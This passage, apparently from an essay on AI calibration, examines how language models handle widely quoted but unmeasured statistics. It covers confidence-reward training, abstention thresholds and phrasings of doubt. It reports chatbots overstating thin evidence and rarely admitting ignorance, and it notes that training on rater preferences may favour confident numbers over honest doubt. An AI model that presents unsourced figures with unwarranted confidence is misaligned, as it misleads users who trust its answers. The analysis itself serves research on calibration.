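Penalties, confidence rewards and semantic entropy all have the same difficulty with inherited figures, because a model can be justifiably confident that a figure is widely quoted even if nobody measured it. Hundreds of documents say that 80% of biodiversity is in Indigenous territories, for example, but there is no evidence that anyone measured this. Most questions don't require the distinction. If nearly every reference work gives the same height for a mountain, surveyors have almost certainly measured it.

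A single confidence score doesn't show which of the two it refers to, and the answer key used in training determines this. Suppose the key lists 80% as the answer to the biodiversity question. Under RLCR, a model that answers "80%" with 95% confidence gets a reward of 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975. If it gives the same answer with only 5% confidence, because no study supports the figure, it gets 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Training would then remove the doubt that a careful reader should have. If the correct answer in the key is instead that no reliable figure exists, answering "80%" with 95% confidence gets −0.9025.

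The penalty rule has the same weakness. A model that is 95% confident that the answer key lists 80% should answer even when the confidence threshold is 90%. Jackson and colleagues took their questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, and the World Bank and FAO have both published the 80% figure, so even a reputable test could have it in its key. Post-training can correct a copied error only when somebody has identified it.

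*Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* (McNeil, 2026) describes a similar problem with everyday medical questions, such as whether magnesium helps people sleep. McNeil, who founded the website Metafact, argues that chatbots almost never answer "we don't know" and can't distinguish claims with thin evidence from those with strong evidence. Most everyday questions lack the decades of research behind famous controversies such as vaccines and autism, and chatbots answer them in private, where nobody else can challenge the answers. His essay is commentary, but it suggests that chatbots' difficulty expressing doubt extends well beyond statistics.

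One possible remedy is to train the two kinds of confidence separately. A model could give one probability that a figure is the usual one and another that a primary source exists, and developers could apply a squared penalty to each. For the 80% figure, a model that gave 95% and 5% would then incur almost no penalty on either. This training would require many examples, both sound and unsound, whose origins somebody had already traced. Producing them takes a lot of work, as Puy and colleagues had to examine thousands of documents to trace two figures. Labels based on a failed search would also be uncertain.

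### Ways of wording the doubt

Besides stating a figure or declining to answer, a chatbot could give a range, report that people often quote the figure but that it found no source, or state the two kinds of confidence separately. No published study appears to have tested these answers on unsourced statistics, so their merits have to be judged mostly from evidence on related problems.

A range is useful if somebody has calculated one. A chatbot asked how much of the world's grain comes from irrigated land could answer "between 18% and 50%, according to one reconstruction" instead of "40%". Nobody has the data to calculate a range for the biodiversity figure, so a model that wrote "60% to 80%" would be fabricating both numbers. Vaguer answers are more likely to be correct. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. But a range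 from 0% to 100% is useless even though it is always correct. A grader that requires an exact match, as Damani and colleagues' did for the questions with missing passages, would also mark every range wrong.

The wording "often quoted, source not found" suits an unsourced statistic better. A reader who has already seen the 80% figure will recognise it and learn what is wrong with it. But the wording reports the result of a search, which a model answering from memory has not run. A model trained on many examples of the phrase might learn to add it to figures that sound unsourced, even when they have a source. A more accurate answer from memory would be "I can't say where this figure comes from".

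After a full-chain check of the kind described earlier, the chatbot could write: "Many reports state that 80% of the world's biodiversity is in Indigenous territories. I followed their references and found no study that measured it." This expresses both kinds of confidence in ordinary English. Giving them as probabilities might confuse readers, as in "I am 5% confident that somebody measured this 80%". Kalai and colleagues warn that numerical confidence can sound unnatural, and give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

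### What caution costs

Caution also suppresses correct figures. At a threshold of 90%, a model that is 85% sure of a census figure should decline to give it, although the figure is probably right. The AA-Omniscience results roughly show the trade-off. Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Claude Fable 5.1, but also 9 fewer right ones. Which is preferable depends on the use, since someone preparing a pub quiz would probably prefer Fable's answers, while someone drafting a law might prefer Gemini's. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the harm it causes, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question and the user.

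Expressions of doubt also help little if models attach them to sound and unsound figures alike, as happened when Pradhan and Goley told models to verify statistics. If a chatbot added "source not found" to national census results, readers would soon learn to ignore the phrase, even when it appeared beside the 80% figure.

Some readers may overlook a warning even when it is justified. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested 11 models on questions about UK public services and recorded how often they abstained. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the institute's research also highlighted that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, partly because they "overlook cues signalling errors" and partly because they consider the system's judgement better than their own.

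Users may also prefer a chatbot that gives them a number, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspected their DataGemma raters did. Training on such preferences could undo some of the caution that penalties and confidence rewards produce. The evidence for this preference is indirect, because the raters did not choose between an unsupported figure and an honest statement that none exists. A test that offered raters this choice, with and without an explanation of the missing source, would show how strong the preference is.

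A user who reads the warning may still leave it out when copying the figure into a report, as writers on irrigation left out the hedges in their sources. A chatbot could instead say only that nobody has measured the share, which would give the user no number to copy. But the user would then be less prepared to recognise the 80% figure when they see it elsewhere.
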